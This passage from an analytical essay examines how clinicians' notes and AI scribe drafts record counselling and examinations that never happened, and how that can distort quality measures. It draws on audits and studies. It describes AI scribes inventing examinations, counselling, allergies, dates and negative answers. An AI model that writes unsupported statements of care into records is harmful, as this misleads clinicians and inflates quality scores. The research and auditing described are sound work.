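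One strength of the survey is that clinicians couldn't know which patients would get it. British researchers tested what happens when clinicians can know. In *Distributing questionnaires about smoking to patients*, they inspected 5,276 general practice records, about half of them from sessions at which researchers had handed patients a questionnaire about smoking. GPs recorded advice against smoking about twice as often in those sessions. They may have given more advice or only recorded more of it, but either way the questionnaire changed the records the researchers were checking.

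Actual counselling at the VA may also have increased mainly before 2009, when the VA was first introducing the screening and the reminder, and the later target may mostly have changed what clinicians recorded. Both documented and patient-reported counselling rose in that earlier period, and by 2009 two-thirds of the men already reported counselling, far above national averages.

### Comparing one clinic with another

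A distorted measure could still rank clinics correctly if the distortion were the same everywhere. If r and f are each the same at every clinic, and r is larger than f, the clinic that counsels more patients will have the higher score.

The related VA study tested something close to this across 21 regional networks. Among 9,896 men with unhealthy drinking, 59.0% reported counselling and 37.4% had it documented. Men with documented counselling were more likely to report it, and the strength of this link didn't vary between networks. The researchers concluded that documentation worked about as well as patient report for comparing care across networks.

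That conclusion seems too generous. The study's overall figures imply an r of about 46% and an f of about 25%, again with patient report as the standard. Because r and f differ by only 21 points, a ten-point difference in reported counselling should change the documented rate by about two points. Reported counselling ranged from 50.4% to 64.9% across the networks, so documented rates should have varied by about 3 points, but they varied by 16, from 28.0% to 44.2%. Chance explains some of that, since each network had only a few hundred men in the study. Some of it probably arose because clinicians in some networks documented more freely for everyone, which can happen without changing the strength of the link the researchers tested.

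While only some clinics use AI scribes, clinics' scores are less likely to be distorted equally. A clinic that counsels 60% of its patients will score 65% if its notes record counselling for 95% of those patients (r) and for 20% of the rest (f). A neighbour with the starting values of 70% and 5% would have to counsel 92% of its patients to match that score.

### Payments for smoking advice in England

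England's Quality and Outcomes Framework is a larger example with weaker data. From April 2004, each general practice could earn about £4,500 a year for recording that it had offered advice to smokers with conditions such as asthma, diabetes and heart disease. *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* quotes the indicator for heart disease, which counted patients whose notes contained "a record that smoking cessation advice has been offered" in the last 15 months.

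In *A comparison of patient recall of smoking cessation advice with advice recorded*, Szatkowski, McNeill and colleagues (2011) compared the records of about two million adults a year with postal surveys of patients. They adjusted the survey results for age, sex and region to estimate how many of the patients in the records would have recalled receiving advice from their practice within the past year. The rates of recorded and recalled advice are so low because they cover all patients, including non-smokers.

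Recorded advice rose from 1.2% of patients in 2000 to 10.9% in 2009, with most of the increase between 2003 and 2005. Recalled advice rose from 6.6% in 2004 to 8.3% in 2008. The two rates agreed well in 2004, but the recorded rate was clearly higher by 2005 and was still higher in 2008.

Better recording of old advice can explain a rise in the recorded rate up to the rate patients recall, but not beyond it. When M is larger than C, some of the credited patients must be outside C, whatever the value of r. Comparing the 10.9% with the 8.3% suggests that patients did not recall at least roughly a quarter of the recorded advice. This estimate is rough because the two rates are a year apart and come from different people. For the same reason, nobody can build the VA's four-way table from the English data.

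Szatkowski and colleagues point out that forgetting is unlikely to explain so sudden a gap, because patients would have had to become much more forgetful within about a year. Fewer than half of the patients returned the surveys, but neither the response rate nor the share of smokers changed much between 2004 and 2005. Prescriptions are a useful check because practices earned nothing extra for them. Recorded advice tripled in the year after the payments began, with no matching rise in prescriptions for nicotine replacement or bupropion, a drug that helps people quit.

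Some GPs may have recorded offers they never made. Others may have mentioned smoking so briefly that the patient didn't take it as advice. But the indicator paid for an offer, and a smoker who declines an offer has still received one. The GP can truthfully record it even if the patient truthfully tells a survey that nobody gave any advice. An AI scribe could draft an accurate sentence about the same exchange, and whether the credit was false would depend on whether the measure counted offers or counselling.

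## How well clinicians' own notes match their visits

Because patients' memories are unreliable, some researchers have recorded visits, watched them or sent actors to pose as patients, and then compared what happened with the notes. Clinicians or their human assistants wrote these notes, mostly before AI scribes existed. Such notes are a fairer standard for an AI draft than a perfect note would be.

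Even a recording misses part of a visit; audio, for example, doesn't capture a silent look at someone's throat. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that compared charts, patients' answers or clinicians' own accounts with direct observation. In one report, video captured a median of only 48% of the content of a visit, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the action. Recordings are a better check on counselling than on examinations, though, because counselling is spoken.

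### Visits by undercover actors

In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues compared 105 notes by 36 VA physicians with recordings of the visits, made secretly by actors posing as patients. They counted 636 errors, or about six per note. In 181 cases the physician charted something that did not happen, and in 455 left out something that did. Ninety percent of the notes contained at least one error.

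Omissions outnumbered false entries by five to two, but most errors that affected billing raised the level of the visit. American insurers pay more for higher-level office visits, which are more complex. The note justified a higher level than the recording did in 21 cases and a lower one in only 4. The notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, while the recordings supported 23. A chart can therefore omit more than it adds and still overstate the work done, if the additions are the entries that determine the billing level. A quality score could be overstated in the same way.

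Weiner and colleagues warn against generalising their error rates, which come from a small group of physicians in one health system. Their totals also aren't specific to counselling.

An earlier team sent actors on 160 unannounced visits to 20 physicians at two VA clinics in 1996 and 1997. The actors filled in a structured report after each visit, and the researchers scored the charts against these reports. They found false entries for 6.4% of the items they measured, more often for examinations and diagnoses than for history-taking and treatment. They doubted that most of the physicians regularly falsified records, but couldn't rule out that some of the false entries were deliberate.

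The 6.4% is a share of all items, so the false-credit rate, f, is higher. For necessary care in what appear to be the same visits, Hrisos and colleagues list a sensitivity of 70%, which is r in the formula, and a specificity of 81%, which makes f 19%. These figures pool very different actions, which the reviewers advise against, so they are only a rough guide to any one measure.

### Symptoms and examinations in emergency departments

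In the most detailed study of false entries, *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine doctors in specialist training through 180 visits at two emergency departments. They told the doctors that the study was about how doctors spend their time, so that the doctors wouldn't take extra care over their notes. The study did not look at counselling.

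The researchers checked two standard parts of the note, the review of systems and the physical examination. In the review of systems, a doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart, lungs and skin. The researchers used audio recordings to check these questions, and observers in the room noted each step of the examination.

The doctors charted a median of 14 systems in the review of symptoms, while the recordings supported a median of 5. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the systems charted as reviewed. For the examination, they could confirm 53.2% of the systems for which the note implied something an observer could see. They scored the doctors generously, counting as many systems as possible from the recordings and as few as possible from the notes.

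The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts that had little to do with the patient's complaint:

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat exams | Heart and lung exams | Abdominal and genitourinary exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

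Each cell gives the number of charted examinations that the observers didn't see, out of all those charted. When a patient came in with stomach pain, the doctor nearly always examined the abdomen, but chart entries for ear examinations were unreliable.

This pattern is worrying for counselling measures, which often apply whatever the reason for the visit. A man who comes in with a sore knee may be due for a conversation about alcohol. If false entries are more common for tasks that seem irrelevant to the visit, they are likely to occur for alcohol counselling. This is my extrapolation, and the study didn't test it.

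Human scribes made little difference. The researchers confirmed 36.7% of the symptom review in visits with a scribe and 40.1% in visits without one. They confirmed 53.6% of the examination with a scribe and 52.8% without. All the visits with scribes were at one of the two hospitals, but the same nine doctors worked at both, so differences between doctors can't explain the result. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

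The study has other limits. Three of the original twelve doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed examination steps that a physician would have noticed, although all scored above 97% on a video test. Observers could also have missed a doctor's brief return to the bedside.

### Counselling and screening

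In older studies, the problem was instead that doctors left most of their counselling out of the notes. *Comparison of patient questionnaire, medical record, and audio tape* (Wilson and McDonald, 1994) compared notes with tapes of 516 visits to general practitioners in Nottinghamshire, England. It counted any mention of smoking or alcohol by the doctor, a much looser standard than Medicare's definition of brief counselling.

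Here are their results beside those from the VA clinics:

| Action | Recorded when it happened (r) | Recorded when it didn't (f) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor discussed alcohol, England | 29% | 0.4% |
| Doctor discussed smoking with a smoker, England | 46% | No more than 1.5% |
| Doctor measured blood pressure, England | 83% | About 5% |
| Necessary care of all kinds, VA clinics | 70% | 19% |

The 5% for blood pressure is probably too high, because a tape doesn't always pick up the measurement. The rates for alcohol and smoking are so low that Wilson and McDonald attributed them to researchers missing a remark on the tape, or to doctors writing down what they already knew about a patient.

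A much larger American study, *How Valid Are Medical Records and Patient Questionnaires for Physician Profiling* (Stange, Zyzanski and colleagues, 1998), found a similar pattern. Nurses observed 4,454 visits to 138 family physicians. According to Hrisos and colleagues, the charts recorded 92% of laboratory tests but only 8% of the dietary advice the nurses heard. Specificity for counselling services was about 100%, so physicians almost never charted counselling they hadn't given.

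The VA actor visits allow a similar comparison for preventive care, which included screening for tobacco and alcohol and advice on smoking and exercise. The actors reported that physicians did 61.7% of what they should have done, while the charts showed 45.8%. Even if every charted item was true, the charts contained only about three-quarters of the preventive care delivered. The physicians were therefore getting too little credit for prevention, although they also charted some examinations they hadn't done.

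The English tapes are weak evidence that clinicians don't invent counselling, because they date from 1987 to 1989, before general practices were paid for recording risk factors. Without payment, doctors had little reason to write a sentence about alcohol, whether or not it was true. None of them used a computer during the visit. Wilson and McDonald predicted that payment would change what doctors recorded, and England's larger payment scheme did change it a decade later.

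More recent evidence is less favourable. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, researchers sent actors with hidden recorders on 217 visits to 59 clinicians in New Jersey between 2017 and 2019. The practices belonged to an insurer's programme that paid them partly for performance in the areas under study. The researchers called an action "fictitious" if it was in the note but not on the recording. The rate of fictitious entries was 18% in the first round of visits and fell to 16% after the clinicians received feedback on their care and notes.

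That rate covers diabetes, back pain, cancer screening, depression, smoking and the review of symptoms, as well as false counselling entries within those topics. The feedback raised the share of visits in which clinicians gave evidence-based smoking guidance from 24% to 58%. Its effect on fictitious smoking entries is uncertain. The odds of a fictitious entry rather than a correct one were 0.84 times as high after the feedback (95% interval 0.46 to 1.54).

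Some of the disagreement between charts and recordings comes from how counselling is defined. Wilhite, Velcani and colleagues (2019), in *Igniting activation*, sent an actor to 109 doctors in training at two urban clinics. He played a patient with heartburn who smoked a pack a day. The actor judged that 46% of the doctors had advised him to quit clearly and well, 48% had done so partly, and 6% had not done so at all. If all of them had written "advised to quit smoking", the sentence would have been false for 6% of them if partial advice counts, and for 54% if it doesn't.

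Screening was easier to find in the chart. Of the 100 charts the researchers could examine, 93 recorded that the man used tobacco, but they gave little indication of whether anyone had tried to help him stop.

### How false entries arose before AI

Stock phrases were a major cause. In more than half of the emergency visits, the doctor used a phrase such as "all other systems negative", which implies that the doctor asked about all 14 systems. Doctors who used such a phrase charted far more systems than those who listed each one separately, but they had discussed nearly the same number, a median of 5 compared with 4. Ignoring these phrases cuts the number of unconfirmed systems by about half, from 1,206 to 597.

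Even without the phrase, the researchers could confirm only 54.2% of the systems listed. Templates probably explain some of the rest. A template fills a note with ready-made text, such as a full set of normal examination findings, and the doctor has to delete whatever doesn't apply. A doctor in a hurry may leave it all in. The ready-made text in the VA's alcohol reminder carried a similar risk.

Weiner et al. (2024), a separate team led by Michael Weiner, compared notes with transcripts of 49 recorded VA primary care visits with 11 clinicians. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The clinic had no scribes, and its records system offered templates that inserted generic findings and lists of the patient's past problems and medications. The team suspected these templates were a source of the unverifiable text but didn't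 measure how much of it came from them.

Their notes also had large gaps. When the clinician raised a psychosocial issue, 92% of notes included what was discussed, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. This may help counselling scores, since the clinician is usually the one who brings up alcohol or smoking. If a patient volunteers that he has been drinking more since his divorce, the note may be less likely to include it.

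A sentence that was true in one note can also be false when copied into a later one. If a doctor starts today's note from a copy of last year's, "Counselled on alcohol use" may describe last year's conversation. Berdahl and colleagues list copied text, templates, drop-down menus and checkboxes as possible sources of the errors they found, but couldn't separate their effects.

Payment rules gave doctors a reason to use these shortcuts. In 1995 CMS introduced policies that tied payment to documentation, so a long list of symptoms and body systems examined could support a higher fee. CMS changed the requirements for office visits starting in 2021, which weakened that incentive. Quality measures create a similar incentive to add sentences about counselling.

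Money can't be the whole explanation, though. VA physicians are salaried, so the inflated billing levels in their notes probably did little to raise their incomes. When a template already includes a full examination, a doctor who only wants to finish the note can overstate the work.

### The baseline for an AI scribe

At the English rates, with r at 29% and f at 0.4%, the chart would show a rate of about 17% if doctors discussed alcohol with 60% of eligible patients. A scribe that raised r to 95% and added no false entries would more than triple the charted rate, to 57%, even if doctors discussed alcohol with no more patients. Few clinics paid for counselling today would start from such a low recording rate, but even a smaller rise of this kind could look like inflation.

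A scribe could also lower the score by making fewer false entries. With the VA clinics' r of 70% and f of 19%, the same doctors would score about 50%. If the scribe eliminated every false entry but recorded the same share of real conversations, the score would drop to 42%. A clinic manager who saw only the score might conclude that the scribe was missing conversations.

Some errors would remain even if doctors had plenty of time and no reason to exaggerate. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, asked specialists to write notes from recordings and transcripts of 97 visits they hadn't attended. Reviewers found made-up content in 20% of the specialists' notes, although the specialists could replay the recordings and nobody would bill from what they wrote. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, which sells an AI scribe.

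These percentages can't serve as a benchmark for AI notes because the researchers counted different things, from single findings to whole notes. When the unit is the whole note, one invented detail counts the same as ten. A fair comparison needs human and AI notes of the same visits, with errors counted by the same rules and separated by subject. An AI scribe that didn't invent ear examinations but occasionally invented alcohol counselling could write a more accurate note than the doctor would have and still make the quality score less accurate.

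## How AI scribes record care that did not happen

When a doctor charts an examination that never took place, the cause is often a template, a stock phrase or a copied note. An AI scribe works from a recording of the visit, so it can also transcribe a word incorrectly, attribute it to the wrong speaker, fill in a section of the note that nobody discussed, or record planned care as already done.

The most detailed evidence on these errors comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations.

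### An audit of three commercial scribes

None of the consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. The planted details don't explain the overall result, because the notes on those 30 consultations had a lower error rate (18.3%) than the notes on the British recordings (43.4%).

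The researchers call the products Scribes A, B and C. Scribes B and C received the audio, while Scribe A received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation. None of the three had access to a patient record.

Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 findings remained.

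At least one of these findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Ninety-three of the findings were an invented name or sex, and 44 were an invented date, such as a calendar date in place of "yesterday". In a real clinic, the patient's record might have prevented many of these. If all the name, sex and date findings are excluded, 24.8% of notes still had at least one finding (20.8% to 29.0%).

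Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. One, a physician and co-author, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 candidates they saw that the models had rated important and then rejected to be real errors. This suggests that the models rejected many real errors and that 31.3% is too low, and a more lenient instruction would have produced a much higher figure. It could also mean that clinicians tend to accept whatever someone flags for them, since these two rejected only one of 46 items.

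Fox and colleagues work for a company that builds evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that notes need checking. They didn't test any of their own products, and they published the transcript evidence for every finding.

Five of the error types they found seem especially likely to create quality credit:

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
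| Telephone history written as an examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Counselling that did not occur, or negative answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Withdrawn splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | A, B |

The table counts findings, and several of the twelve searches could have found the same mistake. The researchers estimate that all 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors. They estimate about 13 distinct errors for the telephone examinations and about 2 for the splint. If the other three types contain repeats at the average rate, the table contains about 43 distinct errors, or one for every 13 notes.

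That figure is rough, and it applies only to this mixture of test consultations. Nor is it a false-credit rate.

Fox and colleagues did not connect the errors they reported with quality measures. The connections below are inferences from how measures award credit, and no study has tested how often such errors change a score.

### Misheard words and wrong speakers

LITFL's *AI Scribes for Clinical Practice* describes the usual design, in which the language model works from a transcript and can't check a doubtful word against the audio. In the audit, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine.

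Doctors report similar mistakes from their own clinics. *AI scribes in practice* (Haysom, 2025) collects examples from a webinar run by Avant, an Australian organisation that insures doctors against legal claims. One doctor's scribe had confused two blood pressure drugs, olmesartan and irbesartan. Another doctor's scribe recorded a patient's "no" as "yes" when the doctor asked about chest pain. A third doctor had seen a letter that wrongly said a patient had epilepsy because the word "not" was missing.

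Reversing a yes or no could easily affect a quality score, while mistaking one drug for a similar one rarely will. If a smoker's "yes" is recorded as a "no", he counts as screened under the tobacco measure, which no longer requires anyone to help him quit. Fox and colleagues found 16 false denials, all from four consultations. In one, the patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

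Words the microphone misses can be as harmful as misheard ones. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The recorded allergy could also raise a clinic's score on a measure of aspirin prescribing, if the measure allowed allergy as an exception.

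Fox and colleagues saw the same behaviour with names. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In every such case, the scribe filled the gap with an invented detail instead of marking it as unknown. The researchers didn't count how often scribes handled a gap correctly, so this isn't evidence that scribes always fill gaps this way.

A scribe can also capture every word and still attribute a statement to the wrong person. One doctor at the Avant webinar had told patients about an upcoming absence from work, and the scribe recorded that the patients were going on holiday or moving house. Similarly, if a doctor encourages a smoker by saying "I gave up ten years ago", the scribe could record the patient as a former smoker, with the same effect on the tobacco measure.

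Scribes can also record casual remarks as clinical facts. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a page for the university's clinicians, gives the example of a patient who says "We've been exhausted with the kids lately". The scribe might write that the patient reports fatigue and increased stress at home. The university calls this a hallucination, but the patient did say something close to it, and the scribe's mistake is to treat small talk as an answer to a medical question.

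### Examinations nobody performed

The clearest false statements in the audit came from telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still contained a physical examination section describing the rash. The scribe had recorded the patient's history as the clinician's own observation.

A likely cause is the format of clinical notes. A note usually has a heading for the examination, and a language model trained on many such notes will tend to put something plausible under it, even when the transcript contains no examination. If the patient describes a red, itchy rash, the model may record that description as an examination finding.

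All 42 findings of this type came from ten consultations. Fox and colleagues had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote, so they couldn't calculate how often scribes make this mistake when no examination is possible.

None of the 42 came from Scribe A, although it wrote half of the notes. This could be because it worked from transcripts, or because its makers designed it differently. Either way, a scribe doesn't have to invent examinations. But Scribe A was the only scribe found to leave out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, which accounted for 53 findings.

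A related error is recording a patient's own reading as a clinical measurement. One patient had taken a temperature of 37°C at home. Scribe C listed it among the vital signs, as if measured during the consultation, and changed it to 13.7°C. There were 13 findings of this general type, from four consultations. A careful reader would notice that 13.7°C is impossible, but a correct home reading under the wrong heading would look normal.

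At the Avant webinar, an unnamed doctor described the best-known case outside a test. The scribe "made up a whole neurological exam when I didn't perform one". The doctor thought the software had probably predicted the rest of the examination from one or two neurological findings mentioned aloud. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* brought the case to a wider audience. The report is credible because the doctor knew what had happened in the room, but Haysom doesn't name the product, and nobody outside the consultation has checked the account.

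The doctor's explanation is plausible. A neurological examination has a standard sequence of reflexes, strength, sensation and coordination, and notes often list all four together. Once one or two are in the text, an AI scribe is likely to add the others.

In *Are AI scribes safe?*, Shryock (2025) interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who studies AI scribes and also reported notes of entire examinations that never took place. Topaz thinks scribes are especially likely to invent examinations, and worries that a busy clinician will overlook a plausible one. Scribes may invent them partly because doctors often examine patients without speaking, so the scribe has no evidence of whether an examination took place. A scribe that assumes a normal examination will sometimes record one that didn't happen, although leaving out everything that wasn't said aloud would omit real examinations.

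An invented examination could satisfy a quality measure, such as one that counts yearly foot examinations in people with diabetes. Suppose a patient says on the telephone that his feet feel fine, and the note reads "Feet: normal sensation". An abstractor who noticed that the visit was by telephone could reject the entry. If the patient had said the same thing in the clinic, the note would contain no sign of the error.

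### Plans, options and changes of mind

Much of what a doctor says in a visit is about things that haven't happened yet. In one test consultation, the clinician was arranging an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to be done if reception had a free slot. Scribe C recorded the ECG as performed in the clinic that day.

Summarising can make a planned test look like a completed one. Clinical notes are terse, and if a model shortens a sentence about booking an ECG to "ECG", it drops the fact that the test was only planned. When the model later expands "ECG" into a full sentence, it may well use the past tense, because most of a clinical note describes things that have already happened.

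This error matters for chart abstraction because, under HEDIS rules, an order doesn't count as evidence of a service. If a scribe changes "ECG to be arranged" to "ECG performed today", the note gains the date and completed action that an abstractor looks for. The same change could give a clinic credit for an eye examination that a patient with diabetes was only supposed to book. Measures that also require a result would be harder to satisfy by accident, since the scribe would have to invent the result too.

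All three scribes made errors of this type, and the 32 findings probably understate how often they did. Across the audit, Claude Opus 5 proposed 552 cases in which a note turned a plan or possibility into a fact. The reviewing models accepted only 4.5% of them, the lowest share of any category. Such wording is often defensible as shorthand, and the models were told to accept any reasonable defence of it.

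Scribes also confused offering a treatment with prescribing it. In one consultation, the clinician discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. If a doctor mentioned nicotine patches and tablets for quitting smoking, a similar error could put a prescription for each in the chart. Those entries might earn credit under a measure that accepts the chart as proof of treatment, but not under NCQA's newer tobacco measure, which credits medicines only when a pharmacy has recorded dispensing them.

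This type of error could also lower a score. A clinic that appears to have prescribed two antibiotics would do worse on a chart-based measure of unnecessary antibiotic use, even if the patient took neither.

In one case in the audit, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then decided against it, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note included "Thumb spica applied". Scribe B made the same kind of error, so the 11 findings came from two distinct errors.

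Scribe A received the conversation as text, so mishearing can't explain its version. The correction was in the transcript, a few words after the proposal, but the scribe treated the withdrawn proposal as the final decision. Fox and colleagues point out that this differs from inventing the splint, which the clinician had mentioned, and from simply dropping a "not". They couldn't fit the error into any of the published categories of scribe error they used, but a single consultation can't show how common it is.

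Doctors often change their minds aloud, so the error could affect measures that count whether a patient received a treatment. A doctor might say "Let's do your flu shot today", then notice that the patient has a fever and postpone the shot. If the note recorded the vaccination as given, the clinic could earn credit on an immunisation measure, and the next doctor might not offer the vaccine.

### Old advice and unasked questions

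The error closest to the alcohol example came from a conversation about aspirin. The clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the drug's risks with the patient. Scribe C recorded that the patient had received this advice in the current consultation.

Every important word in that note was also in the conversation. The scribe misstated who gave the advice and when, and it turned a question into a statement. A check that only searched the transcript for the words "aspirin" and "risks" would find both and pass the note.

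The same could happen to the fifty-year-old man with the alcohol questionnaire. His doctor might ask "Has anyone talked to you about cutting down?", hear that someone did last year, and move on to his blood pressure. A scribe that made the aspirin error would write "Counselled on alcohol use and ways to cut down", and the clinic could then report him as counselled.

A scribe could write the same sentence based on a remark about a future discussion, such as "We should talk about your drinking next time", or a leaflet that the doctor handed over without comment. Fox and colleagues don't report either case, but each combines errors that the audit found.

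The 20 findings of this type also include negative answers to questions that nobody asked, so fewer than 20 are about counselling. For example, a note might say that the patient denies a symptom that was never discussed. If a person or program then coded an invented "denies falls" or "does not smoke", it could count as a screening in a quality measure.

An invented negative answer is more harmful than a missing screening. If the chart has no entry about falls, a nurse or a software reminder may prompt someone to ask. Once the chart contains "denies falls", the quality measure may count the screening as done, and the prompt may disappear.

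The audit probably wasn't very sensitive to falsely recorded counselling. Claude Opus 5 discarded 7,780 of its 13,678 candidates as unimportant before any other model saw them, and nobody checked the discarded ones. An extra sentence about healthy drinking looks minor beside a wrong dose or an invented allergy. The reviewing models rated only four of the 20 surviving findings as highly important, although a separate grading of how errors might affect patients put 15 in its most serious category. An audit built around quality measures would have to look specifically for falsely recorded counselling.

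Invented dates could also lead to credit, because abstractors need to know when a service took place. Many of the invented dates that Fox and colleagues found were fairly harmless. For example, a patient said that a pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". A scribe in a real clinic would have the visit date and could reasonably infer the date of "yesterday", but "mid-morning" would need another source.

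Invented years are a greater concern. In one American visit, the scribe changed "last December" to December 2025, which contradicted the age the patient gave. Fox and colleagues found 21 cases of invented years, all from two consultations. Some cancer screenings count only if they took place within a certain number of years. If a patient said she had a colonoscopy "a while back" and the scribe supplied a recent year, an overdue test could appear up to date.

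### Consent statements at Sharp HealthCare

Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, began using a scribe from the company Abridge in April 2025. In announcing the rollout, Abridge (2025) quoted Brian Lichtenstein, a Sharp physician and informatics executive, as saying, "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen". He meant that even a thorough doctor might document only eight of ten things done, and that the scribe could help capture the other two.

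Seven months later, a patient accused Sharp of writing down something that didn't happen. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025. According to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review, which obtained the complaint, he learned that the appointment had been recorded only when he read his medical notes. Fisher Phillips' *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings* gives the filing date as November 26.

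The notes stated that Saucedo had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", and he says both statements are false. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. De Marco (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that the proposed class action seeks damages, corrections to medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. By the suit's estimate, the clinics may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, but that figure doesn't show how many charts contain a false statement of consent.

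According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised to Saucedo and acknowledged the recording. Sharp has declined to comment. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as still open some months later. By then, patients had brought similar suits against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. No court appears to have ruled on whether the statements in the Sharp notes were false.

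It is also unclear whether a language model wrote the statements. According to De Marco's account of the complaint, Abridge inserted them automatically. But *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, a Medscape report, quotes a passage from the complaint that calls them "boilerplate language" and blames the defendants for using it without a reliable process for obtaining consent. If that is right, the statements were fixed text and could be false without any error by the model.

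Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission, according to EMARKETER. A standard sentence saying that the patient consented would be false whenever the clinician forgot to ask. The recording could show whether the clinician asked, if it began early enough to include the request. But the clinic reportedly told Saucedo that the file might stay on Abridge's servers for only about a month.

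The lawsuit does not involve a quality measure, but a standard sentence about counselling would have the same effect on a score. Suppose a clinic's software added "Counselled on alcohol use" to the note of every patient with a positive screen. The recording rate, r, and the false-credit rate, f, would both be 100%. If abstractors accepted the sentence, the clinic would score 100% whether its doctors had counselled every patient or none.

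## How often AI notes add or omit care

Most studies that count errors in AI-drafted notes find that AI scribes omit things more often than they invent them. An omitted conversation about alcohol lowers the recording rate, r, and an invented one raises the false-credit rate, f. But these counts aren't enough to predict that AI scribes will lower counselling scores, because most of the studies compare AI drafts with everything that happened in the visit. Whether a clinic's score falls depends on how the new notes compare with the ones its doctors used to write.

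### Physicians checking their own drafts

The most useful figures from real visits come from UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians volunteered to try a scribe in July and August 2024. They used it for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report what they found:

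| Error | What the survey form asked about | Notes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Something the physician would have written without the AI | 64 | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate content that nobody discussed | 41 | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Something people did discuss, but which the draft misattributed or included by mistake | 33 | 9.3% |

At UC Davis, omissions were more common than either hallucinations or accidental inclusions. But hallucinations and accidental inclusions both put something in the note that doesn't belong there, and their counts add up to 74, though some notes may have had both. The scribe therefore added material about as often as it omitted it.

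The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Nineteen notes had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, an error they rated 3. Another contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave, which they rated 0.

Invented advice is the error that matters most for a counselling measure, and it seems to be missing from the count. All 41 hallucinations in the published results are rated 1 or more, and the 0 row is labelled "no concerns". If physicians considered an invented sentence about counselling harmless, it probably went into that row with the notes that had no hallucinations.

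The physicians worked from memory and didn't check the drafts against recordings. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of a single medical group, also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes, and found hallucinations and omissions infrequent. Clinicians can easily recognise an examination they didn't do, but four hours and ten patients later they are less likely to remember a one-minute discussion of smoking that the draft left out.

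### Tests with a known conversation

Researchers can look for omissions more thoroughly when they have the whole conversation. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial AI scribes ran. The residents then searched the 44 draft notes for errors, and two reviewers classified the errors.

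Thirty-one of the drafts contained a total of 127 errors, of which 88 were omissions, 10 were additions, and the rest were wrong outputs or irrelevant or misplaced text. One product made 55 omissions and 3 additions, and the other made 33 and 7, so a clinic's choice of product could affect its score even if both make about the same number of errors.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played five scribes recordings of 14 simulated visits and graded the notes against a checklist of key elements for each visit. The four commercial scribes omitted between 13.3% and 18.7% of the elements, about 17% on average, and made errors of commission on another 0.9% to 1.9%. A free scribe omitted 34.1% and made errors of commission on 6.9%.

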